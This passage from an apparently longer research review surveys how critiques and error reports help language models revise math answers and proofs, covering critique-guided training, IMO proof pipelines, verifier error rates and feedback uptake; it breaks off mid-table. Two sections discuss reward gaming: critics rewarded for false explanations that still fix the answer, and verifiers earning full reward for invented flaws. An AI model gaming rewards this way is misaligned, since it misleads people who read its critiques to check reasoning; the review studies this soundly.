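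Part of that benefit came from extra computation. The method generates more critiques and revisions for problems that the solver gets wrong, and removing these extras reduced the gain by about half on GSM8K and a third on MATH. The baseline did not get a comparable number of new attempts at hard problems.

### Persistent failures and Critique-GRPO

*Critique-GRPO* starts with a pilot study of problems that models still failed after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts on 29% of its 4,000 training problems, and Qwen3-8B did so on 3.75%. Both models then revised their failed attempts after receiving one of three messages.

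| Message | Qwen2.5-7B: correct revisions | Qwen2.5-7B: problems solved | Qwen3-8B: correct revisions | Qwen3-8B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2.1% | 7.1% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Verdict and the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 20.0% |

The step-by-step critiques did far better, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Their rate of correct revisions counts only the failures for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique, which were about 60% of failures for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Qwen3-8B. Over all failures, the rates would be 21.9% and 5.3%, and the critiques' lead over a bare verdict for Qwen3-8B would shrink to two percentage points.

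The middle row is also strange because the solvers succeeded about as rarely with the answer as with the verdict alone, even though copying the answer would have scored close to 100%. They seem to have made little use of either short message, so both messages are weak baselines. GPT-4o's critiques, by contrast, could supply a method. The critique in the published example gives the right formula and ends with the right answer.

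The training algorithm uses such revisions as follows:

1. The solver writes seven attempts at a problem.
2. GPT-4o critiques them, and the solver revises them.
3. One revision joins the seven attempts, preferably a correct one.
4. Each of the eight solutions earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and makes solutions with a positive result more likely.

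If all seven attempts fail and there is no revision, every reward is zero, the same as the average, and the solver learns nothing. Adding one correct revision raises the average to 0.125. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the revision 0.875 and each failure −0.125. The solver learns to write the revision directly from the problem, without being given the failed attempt or the critique. An added weighting gives relatively more influence to words in the revision that the solver would otherwise have been unlikely to write.

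A variant that used only verdicts improved on ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it accounted for 2.0 of the 4.4 points gained, and adding critiques accounted for the other 2.5 (figures are rounded). For Qwen3-8B, verdicts accounted for 1.6 points and critiques for 2.2. Most of these gains come from very small tests. Qwen2.5-7B solved nine more problems on AMC and two more on AIME, which account for 83% of its average gain. Qwen3-8B solved seven more problems across the same two tests, which account for about two thirds of its gain.

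The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own attempts and could see the correct answer, its average score reached 68.1%, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic. Without the correct answer, it reached 66.1%, about the same as the 66.0% from training with true verdicts alone.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* later used the method as a baseline, and training with it made both solvers worse. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 34.1% to 31.9%, while ordinary GRPO reached 45.4%, and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B also declined. Those solvers were much weaker, and this version generated a revision only when all seven attempts had failed. The result suggests that the method's success depends heavily on the solver and the training settings.

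### Correcting one step or continuing from the error

InT changes much less of the failed attempt. Yang and colleagues use the replacement steps described earlier, which were written with access to a reference solution. They train the solver to reproduce the steps before the first error, followed by the replacement step, and discard the rest of the attempt. They then train the solver with ordinary reinforcement learning.

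Yang and colleagues tested these choices on 235 problems before the reinforcement learning. The solver solved 202 of them at least once when it trained on the earlier steps and the replacement. It solved 162 when it trained without the earlier steps, and 111 when training also included a correct continuation after the replacement. They suggest that copying a continuation leaves the solver with less variety to explore later.

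InT's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than the reported averages suggest. Those averages, 33.7% for InT and 28.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning, include accuracy on the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the lead is 3.0 points instead of 5.5. A problem counts as solved on two of those sets if any of eight attempts succeeds. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6% with InT, but ordinary reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%.

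The solver averaged 28.7% on the four test sets when it trained on whole solutions that it had rewritten with access to the reference, compared with 32.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A replacement step is usually shorter than 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000, so correcting one step keeps the training text close to what the solver would write anyway. Yang and colleagues think this makes the text easier to learn from.

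*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* proposes a method called CriticOPD. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a small student model writes an attempt, and a larger teacher model scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. Because the teacher tends to follow the student's errors, CriticOPD gives it the correct answer and has it critique the failed attempt. The student keeps its text up to and including the *last* error, then continues from there with the critique as added input. The teacher also has the critique when it scores this continuation, but the student trains on the continuation without the critique.

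The critique makes the teacher's scores much more useful. In a test of 132 errors, the teacher scored continuations that corrected the error higher than those that carried on from it. The gap, measured in log-probability per token relative to the student, was 0.24 without the critique and 1.47 with it.

CriticOPD keeps the errors, so its student practises recovering from them, whereas InT removes the first error and trains the solver to avoid it. CriticOPD's student became slightly better at revising its own reasoning as it wrote. On OlympiadBench problems outside the training data, when continuing from partial solutions taken from failed attempts, its success rate was 2.3 points higher on average than that of an ordinarily distilled student, and about 4 points higher near the end of those attempts. The two students had matching success rates when they continued from correct partial solutions.

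The specific critique added little to the final accuracy, though. Replacing it with a generic request lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which suggests that about five sixths of the gain over ordinary distillation would remain without any explanation of the error. The strongest competing method, in which the teacher briefly takes over the writing, came within a point of CriticOPD for both students.

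### Critics fitted to one solver

RefCritic and Critique-RL both treat a critique as useful if a particular solver succeeds after reading it. This reward can't distinguish a true explanation from a false one that happens to lead to the right answer. In the divisibility trace, a critic could falsely object to the count of 33 in Step 2 and recommend listing all the numbers. The solver might then reach 67, and the critic would earn the full reward. A correct explanation that the solver could not use would earn nothing for the revision. A critic trained this way might raise accuracy and still mislead a person who reads its critiques to check the reasoning.

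Fitting a critic to one solver can make sense because a critique's usefulness depends on the solver reading it, and on whether that solver's errors are slips or misconceptions. If the critic will only ever serve that solver, learning which critiques help it is an advantage. A judgement reward also ties the critic to whether the original answer was right, which doesn't depend on the solver.

Some evidence suggests that these critics learn more than the habits of a single solver. The RefCritic critics were trained without step labels, but their F1 scores on ProcessBench rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for the Qwen critic and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the DeepSeek critic, so they had become better at finding real errors. However, the judgement reward alone may have caused the improvement, and ProcessBench tests whether a critic locates an error, not whether its explanation is correct.

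Critiques also transfer between solvers to some extent. Xi and colleagues selected critiques by whether Llama 3 8B could use them, yet a 3-billion-parameter critic trained on those critiques helped Qwen2.5 solvers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on MATH. RefCritic raised the accuracy of QwQ, a stronger reasoning model, on the 2025 AIME by 1.5 points when it screened 32 answers before a vote. That test used only the critic's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether QwQ could have used the advice.

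Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained critic avoids the circularity differently, by learning to match critiques informed by a reference solution. For critics trained on revision success, a direct test would be to train one critic with each of two solvers and then swap the solvers. If the critiques lost most of their value after the swap, the critics would have learned how to prompt a particular solver more than how to explain its errors.

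## Proof-writing systems that revise against an error report

Most of the training methods above depend on a final answer that a program can compare with the right one. Proofs usually can't be checked this way, because the problem states the conclusion and only the argument can be wrong. A system that writes proofs in ordinary language therefore relies on its critic both to guide each revision and to determine when to stop.

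### The 2025 Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, each worth seven points for a complete proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for these problems from prompts alone, without training a model:

1. The solver writes a solution. Its prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and asks for partial results instead of guesses.
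2. The solver reviews and improves its own work.
3. A verifier checks the solution step by step and writes a "bug report".
4. Optionally, the model reviews the report and deletes false complaints.
5. The solver revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five separate checks, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

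The second step mainly gives the model more thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models tested, is limited to 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them all on the first attempt.

The bug report separates *critical errors*, which break the argument, from *justification gaps*, where the claim may be true but the solution doesn't establish it. In the divisibility trace, adding 50 and 33 is a critical error. Writing that 33 integers are divisible by 3, without saying why 100 ÷ 3 should be rounded down, is at most a gap. After a critical error, the verifier skips every step that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. After a gap, it assumes that the claim is true and checks the rest. The solver therefore receives a list of separate problems, without the later errors that merely follow from an earlier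 one. The prompt also forbids the verifier to correct anything, so the report contains locations and explanations but no fixes.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems, worth 83% of the points, with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. For the baseline, MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best. The models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%.

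Huang and Yang conclude that the gain isolates the contribution of their pipeline. That is fair for the pipeline as a whole, but besides revision it includes extra thinking, stricter selection and repeated independent runs, and the baseline does not use the same amount of computation.

They describe the verifier's reliability only from experience, saying that it seldom misses a critical error and sometimes flags trivial gaps. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested the same prompt with a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. On 204 competition proofs, a majority vote of five judgements accepted 87% of the correct proofs, but only 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A general-purpose prompt did far worse, at 18%, so the prompt's wording matters a great deal.

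Training the judge helped less than it first appeared to. With another prompt, reinforcement learning raised the share of the judge's accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. But on problems with checkable answers, that share rose by only two points, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had learned to recognize the style of a weak proof more than its mathematical errors.

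### Checking the critiques

A verifier can give a proof the right score for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and then score it 1 if complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, or 0 if fatally flawed. The reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's, so a verifier could earn the full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof 0, even if it blamed a sound step.

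Their remedy was *meta-verification*. Experts rated the verifier's analyses, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgement raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier that helped set the reward also measured the improvement, so the figures may overstate it. Shao and colleagues did not report whether a prover revises better with the improved analyses than with the original ones. This comparison would have been valuable because the two verifiers differ mainly in the quality of their analyses.

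They then trained a prover to write a proof followed by an analysis of its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-analysis. A prover that writes a worthless proof can still receive 0.24 if it correctly scores the proof 0, but it receives nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Before this training, the prover tended to approve its own proofs even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

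The prover can revise in two ways. In the simpler one, it rereads its proof and self-analysis and tries again, until it gives its proof full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the average score rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. The team scored these proofs with its own verifier, which it had trained the prover to score well on.

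For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search:

1. The prover writes 64 proofs, and the system generates 64 analyses of each.
2. The system selects the 64 highest-scoring proofs and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report a flaw.
3. The prover writes one revision for each pair, and the revisions join the pool.
4. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

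Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90.

Checking critiques also improves verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, which uses one component to propose possible errors and another to judge each one separately. Judging a named error is easier than searching a whole proof for one. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports results for a fairly weak open model that was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of invalid solutions, compared with 69.2% for a vote among 16 ordinary judgements and 54.4% for a single judge. It also beat voting at every matched token budget.

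### Scores round by round

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest record of what each round adds. The system adapts the DeepSeek search to three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the released model, one trained on examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. Two of the three each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts only proofs that receive full marks in all 16 judgements. If none does, it selects up to 16 promising proofs and gives the solvers up to eight critiques of each.

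The table shows cumulative results on 30 development problems. A jury of three models from other companies scored the accepted proofs out of a total of 210 points. The version working alone used its own, similarly strict acceptance rule.

| After round | Reinforcement-trained version alone: accepted | Points | All three versions: accepted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 47 | 13 | 91 |
| 2 | 12 | 82 | 23 | 160 |
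| 3 | 16 | 109 | 24 | 167 |
| 4 | 20 | 137 | 24 | 167 |
| 6 | 22 | 151 | 25 | 167 |
| 8 | 23 | 152 | 25 | 167 |

The first round contained only fresh attempts, so the later gains came from revised proofs. The full system made nearly all of its gain in the second round. It accepted only one proof after the third round, and the jury scored that proof zero.

A separate test suggests that more fresh attempts would not have achieved the same. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled the reinforcement-trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256, accepted problems rose from 13 to 14 and the score rose by 5 points. In the table, that version's second round also added 128 attempts, all revisions, and brought five more problems and 35 more points. The comparison is inexact because the doubling test used a looser acceptance rule, which left fewer problems to gain, and because revisions use extra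 tokens to read old proofs and critiques. Still, the difference is large, and an outside jury awarded the points.

At the 2026 IMO, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. Official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Revision contributed less here than one might expect from the development results, since three of the four complete proofs came from the first round. The system continued working on Problem 6 after the contest, and in the eighth round it produced a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

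### From competitions to research

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, applies a similar loop to research questions. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on Gemini: a generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it, and a reviser corrects it. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia can also search the web, which reduced invented citations but left subtler errors, such as citing a real paper for a result it does not contain.

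Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because the model, when given the finished solution without the thinking behind it, found flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that a long line of thought may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. Rethlas, an open-source agent that Liu describes, follows the same principle. Its generator keeps a record of earlier attempts, but each draft goes to a new verifier that receives only the draft and its references. The verifier's report lists critical errors, gaps and hints for repair, and the loop ends only when the report lists no errors or gaps.

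A single loop of this kind works poorly on long arguments because it follows one approach and rereads the whole draft every round. In Liu's example, three Rethlas runs on a problem about matroids (structures that generalize linear independence) produced no proof that passed. Danus, a later system, splits such problems into small claims and runs a separate loop of proof and checking for each. It solved the matroid problem in about five days with 3,157 verified claims, of which the final proof needed 499. Liu works on these systems, and the cases are selected successes.

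In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) add a formal check at the end. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof, and another either accepts it or reports where a problem is, with evidence. Once the verifier accepts, the prover translates the proof into Lean. A person confirms that the Lean version makes the same assumptions and reaches the same conclusion, and Lean checks the steps between. This guarantees the Lean proof but not the prose proof, whose argument may differ. Le Duc and Liberti announced solutions to five of the 2025 IMO problems and nearly a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. In their November 2025 version, they warn readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, because the translation and human checks were unfinished.

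### How often accepted proofs are wrong

The share of accepted proofs that turn out to be wrong varies enormously.

| System and problems | Accepted proofs reviewed | Found wrong | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, open Erdős problems | 200 | 137 | Mathematicians |
| Aletheia, FirstProof (two runs) | 12 | 3 | Majority of experts |
| QED, research problems | 17 | 0 | Experts in each field |
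| Nemotron, development problems | 25 | 2 | Jury of models |

The Erdős problems come from a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia attempted 700 that the database listed as open and returned 212 answers, 12 of which the reviewers could not classify. Of the 200 classified answers, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The other 13, or 6.5% of the classified answers, solved the problem he intended.

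FirstProof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved six, counting the better of two runs for each, though the runs also produced three unacceptable answers to those six. The model was newer than the one used on the Erdős problems, which probably explains some of the improvement.

*QED* (2026) describes another system that separates the prover from the verifier. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts upheld all 17. With so few cases, a true error rate as high as 16% is still plausible.

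Much of the variation probably comes from how rarely the solver is right. If almost every candidate is wrong, even a strict verifier can accept more bad proofs than good ones. Revision makes this worse by giving the solver more chances to get a flawed proof past the verifier. If the verifier wrongly approves 5% of flawed proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten flawed revisions passes is about 40%.

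Repeated checks reduce this risk, but they also reject more correct proofs. If a correct proof passes each check with probability 0.9, it has a 59% chance of passing all five checks and a 19% chance of passing all 16. Moshkov and colleagues measured this trade-off on 300 proofs, again treating the outside jury's scores as correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
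|---|---|---|
| Example-trained version, 8 of 8 judgements | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Two trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three versions, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| Two trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

They chose the strict rule because accepting a flawed proof ends the search, while a correct proof that fails one check stays in the pool.

More checks do not help when the checkers all miss the same error, so how a system searches for errors may matter as much as how many times it checks. All 24 judgements approved the proof that the jury scored zero, even though the proof relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Liu describes a similar case in number theory, where twelve rounds of checks by leading models found no error in a draft proof. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the draft, using a model older than one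 of those that had missed it.

### Comparisons without the error report

These results show that revision loops can produce correct proofs for hard problems, but not how much the content of the error report contributes, because none of these teams reports a matched run in which the solver is told only that its proof failed. Wang and colleagues' work on equivalence proofs had the same limitation.

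Feng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of revision for proofs in prose. They gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system on the same base model, with about twice the computation per problem. Deep Think solved eight. But the comparison removes the whole agent, including the separate verifier, and using only problems that Aletheia had already solved favours Aletheia. Aletheia had also found existing solutions in the literature for five of the problems, and Deep Think missed four of those. It solved seven of the other eight. Searching the literature may therefore explain more of the gap than revision does.

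For formal proofs, the ablation in *OProver* (2026) removed both the proof checker's error messages and every round after the first. The smaller model's success rate on a set of Olympiad problems fell from 21.7% to 15.8%, but the ablation doesn't show how much of that drop came from losing the error messages.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* tests the effects of the failed proof and the error message separately. Two models received a failed Lean proof (the same one each time), the checker's error message, both, or neither, and then made four attempts at each problem. Some received the placebo mentioned earlier, an error message from a different problem. The table counts problems solved at least once.

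| What the solver sees besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the correct message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and another problem's message | 27 | 12 |
| The correct message alone | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's message alone | 47 | 32 |

When Qwen was shown its failed proof, the content of the error message clearly mattered. But the correct message only offset the harm from showing the proof, and a simple request worked at least as well. Most of the recovery came from 50 failed proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean's syntax, so the message largely helped Qwen correct notation. The message did not help DeepSeek-Prover.

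Revision did not beat fresh attempts in longer runs either. On 11 problems with up to 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it saw its failed proofs and their error messages, and in an estimated 62.8% when it started afresh each time. DeepSeek-Prover's figures were 24.5% and 75.3%. When each method had 200,000 tokens, fresh attempts led by 26 percentage points for Qwen, though this lead is statistically uncertain, and by 74 points for DeepSeek-Prover.

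This is the best available control, but it may not apply to the prose systems. Both models are small, Qwen ran with its extended thinking turned off, and a checker's message often contains little information about the mathematical idea. The Nemotron results instead favor revision, since a second batch of attempts achieved much more when it revised selected proofs than when it started from scratch. However, those revisions started with both a promising proof and critiques of it, so the advantage could have come from either.

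## What the solver does with a critique

A correct critique repairs a solution only if the solver then changes its answer and the new answer is right. Final accuracy alone cannot show which of these steps failed, so some researchers have measured them separately.

### Whether the answer changes

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked critiques across 4,181 competition problems from a cleaned version of Omni-MATH. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b played every role in two designs. In the *pipeline*, a planner outlines an approach, an executor writes a candidate answer, and a dedicated reviewer approves it or sends it back with advice. In *broadcast*, three peers discuss the problem openly, share one current candidate answer, and submit it only when all three approve.

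The pipeline's reviewer was more precise. When it objected, the answer really was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in broadcast. Three measures show what happened next:

- The **coupling rate** is the share of objections to wrong answers after which the next candidate had a different answer. It was 33.6% in the pipeline and 93.5% in broadcast.
- The **reviewer-guided repair rate** is the share of those objections after which the answer became right. It was 5.1% in the pipeline and 28.6% in broadcast.
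- The **neglect rate** is the share of wrong first candidates whose answer was still the same at the end of the attempt. It was 48.8% in the pipeline and 26.2% in broadcast.

In one trace, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. Such failures to change the answer explain only part of why the pipeline made fewer repairs than broadcast. Broadcast's repair rate was 5.6 times the pipeline's because its answers changed about 2.8 times as often and each change was about twice as likely to make the answer right (about 31% versus 15%).

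The measures also count any objection to a wrong answer as useful, even if the reviewer's reason is false, so an executor that correctly rejected a false explanation but kept its wrong answer would lower the coupling rate. Neglect includes wrong answers that the reviewer never flagged. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the wrong answers, which could account for up to half of the neglect.

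The table compares the two designs with a single attempt and with one model that retries after a failure.

| Method | Solved on first submission | Solved in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| One model, retrying | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Broadcast | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

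The last three methods allowed up to three submissions, and an evaluator with the right answer reported whether each was correct. The final accuracies therefore depend on oracle information. Retrying used by far the fewest tokens per additional problem solved. Compared with retrying, the pipeline used about 5.5 million extra tokens for each additional problem it solved. Yang and colleagues did not test how many problems a single model would solve with that many tokens.

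They caution that the comparison is between whole designs, which differ in what the models can see, how they discuss the problem and who must approve an answer. Their figures suggest that uptake was not the main reason for broadcast's higher accuracy. Within an attempt, review raised the share of right answers only slightly more in broadcast (6.7 points) than in the pipeline (5.8 points), because broadcast also lost more right answers. Most of broadcast's lead on first submissions probably came from better first candidates. With Gemma 3 27B as the solver on 835 of the problems, broadcast again had much higher uptake (74.2% against 9.2%), but the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%).

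Yang and colleagues also changed how the critique reached the executor. In the original pipeline, final accuracy was 85.2% and the coupling rate was 33.6%. Requiring the executor to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point lowered these to 82.5% and 17.5%. The executor could satisfy that instruction with one sentence and leave its answer unchanged. Placing the critique directly in the executor's working context, instead of in a separate advice field, raised accuracy slightly to 86.3%, although uptake fell, with a coupling rate of 22.7%. Simply allowing more rounds of review within each attempt also produced 86.3% accuracy.

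### Different responses to the same feedback

A solver may have good reason to ignore a critique that could be wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues removed this reason by giving models exact reports that list every remaining violation of a text constraint. They allowed 19 models up to eight revisions on 480 cases for each of three kinds of constraint. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, but several other recent models did much worse, including Qwen3.7 Plus at 69.0%.

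Better first drafts do not explain these differences. Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B both revised the same GLM-4 drafts to meet an exact word count. Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 in 8.3%. Llama also did better when revising the other models' drafts than when revising its own.

To see how models translate a report into an edit, Jiang and colleagues kept a text fixed and varied only the requested change in length. Some models changed the length by more than requested, while others hardly changed it. For one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the median change was zero words for every request tested between deleting 10 words and adding 20. Larger Qwen3 models did not consistently make more accurate edits.

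Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of constraint, exactly repeated an earlier draft. Runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. For GLM-4 9B, deleting the earlier dialogue raised the chance of a new draft at the next step by 49 percentage points, but raised final success by only 5 points, to 8.3%.

As in Feedback Friction, these failures don't necessarily show resistance, since a model that can't track its word count will miss the target even if it tries to comply. Exact reports on word counts also specify the fix, so the best models' near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they would use a critique of a proof.

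Results on other tasks support the view that using feedback is partly a separate skill from solving problems. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive attempts in which the model saw its earlier answers and feedback on them. On 40 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart with independent attempts and 51.7 points apart with feedback. On 30 instruction-following tasks, feedback reduced the gap among seven models from 33.3 points to 6.7. Some models resubmitted the same answer. Other revisions addressed all the feedback but broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. The coupling rate would count these revisions as successful uptake.

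On writing tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that the same critique helped some solvers more than others, and that larger critics did not reliably produce larger improvements. These results support the earlier argument for fitting a critic to one solver.

### Recovery without a written correction

A solver can also recover from an error without any sign of the recovery in the trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the private thinking of four reasoning models. Each model continued from the mistake, finished thinking and wrote a final answer.

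On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ended their thinking with the wrong result but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected mistakes openly more often (42.7%) and silently less often (20.1%).

The models might have remembered the answers or solved the problem again after they finished thinking. Phan and colleagues tested these explanations by using newly written problems and by hiding the question, so that the model had only the flawed thinking to work from. Silent recoveries still occurred in both tests, but they were rare when the errors were the model's own. On the same kind of problem, about 5% to 11% of the traces that ended in a wrong result led to a right final answer. An inserted mistake resembles a slip, since the model would not normally make it, whereas its own mistakes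 may reflect misconceptions that it can't detect.

To look for the mechanism, Phan and colleagues compared the models' internal activations as they wrote right answers after flawed thinking and after sound thinking. At layer ℓ, they define the *critique vector* as

> *v*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average over questions of (*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> after flawed thinking − *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> after sound thinking)

where *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the average activation over the words of the final answer. Translated into vocabulary, this direction corresponds to words such as "Wait", "however" and "Nope". Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, a technique known as *steering*, should therefore make it more critical.

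Qwen3-4B normally recovered from 77% of inserted errors. Adding the steering vector raised the rate to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to just over 50%. Adding the vector also raised the share of ProcessBench errors that the models found by about 5 points. The direction therefore influences whether a model finds and corrects errors. It may represent more a general tendency to doubt than knowledge of where the error is, since Qwen3-4B also became slightly worse at recognizing correct solutions.

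The gains were much smaller on ordinary problems. Adding the vector changed accuracy on MATH-500 by at most 1.4 points. Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but the unsteered model had scored 96% on that test elsewhere in the study. The lower baseline suggests a problem with the set-up, such as the answer format, so the gain may not reflect better reasoning.

### How right answers become wrong

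Suppose the solver has corrected the divisibility trace and answers 67. A mistaken critic objects that the solver subtracted all 16 multiples of 6, although each should count once. Each should count once, but adding 50 and 33 counted them twice, so subtracting 16 leaves each counted once. A solver that accepts the objection adds the 16 back and returns to 83, which is a harmful flip.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the pipeline kept its right answer after 92% of false alarms, compared with 71% for broadcast. The separation between reviewer and executor that let valid objections go unused also protected the pipeline from false ones. A higher coupling rate is therefore not always an improvement. It helps most when objections are usually right, but broadcast combined high uptake with a less precise reviewer.

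A false alarm can also trigger needless revisions in formal work. *FormalRx* (2026) checks whether a statement translated into Lean still means the same as the original. Over three rounds of refinement, its feedback corrected 4, 6 and 3 translations, but 2 correct ones became wrong in each round. With a different checker, the first round made 5 correct translations wrong and fixed none. The losses came from unnecessary revisions.

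Asking a model to reconsider its answer can lower accuracy even without a critique. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* had 29 open models revise their own answers. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on questions about causation. In six cases with detailed counts, models lost between 1.4% and 19.1% of their right answers.

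The highest rate came from Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, although its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. In the ablation by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, the same model scored 85.3% on GSM8K before any training. Many of its first answers here were therefore probably incomplete or in the wrong format, so the large gain is poor evidence that it can correct its own reasoning.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. In a test of five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, every prompt lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to change the answer increased the number of correct answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

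Once a wrong answer is corrected, it usually stays correct. *BiVerify* (2026) tracked a self-correction method for mathematics through several rounds. Of the 288 initially wrong answers that became right at some point, only 27 were wrong again at the end.

One remedy is to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a revision will help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* trained a gate to decide whether to revise, using signals like the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. But on the causal questions, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether every gate was tested on data separate from its training data.

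A second remedy is to compare the old and new versions before replacing the old one. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps the current proof unless a model, reading both proofs and their error messages, judges the new one more likely to succeed after further repair. This can prevent bad revisions from accumulating, but it depends on how well the model judges. The starting proof also matters, as in repeated repairs of ten wrong proofs of one theorem, success varied more between starting proofs than between runs from the same proof.

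### Training a solver to keep or change its answer

Gates and comparisons leave the solver as it is. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning to teach it when to change an answer. The solver answers a science question, receives a message about its answer, and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
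| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
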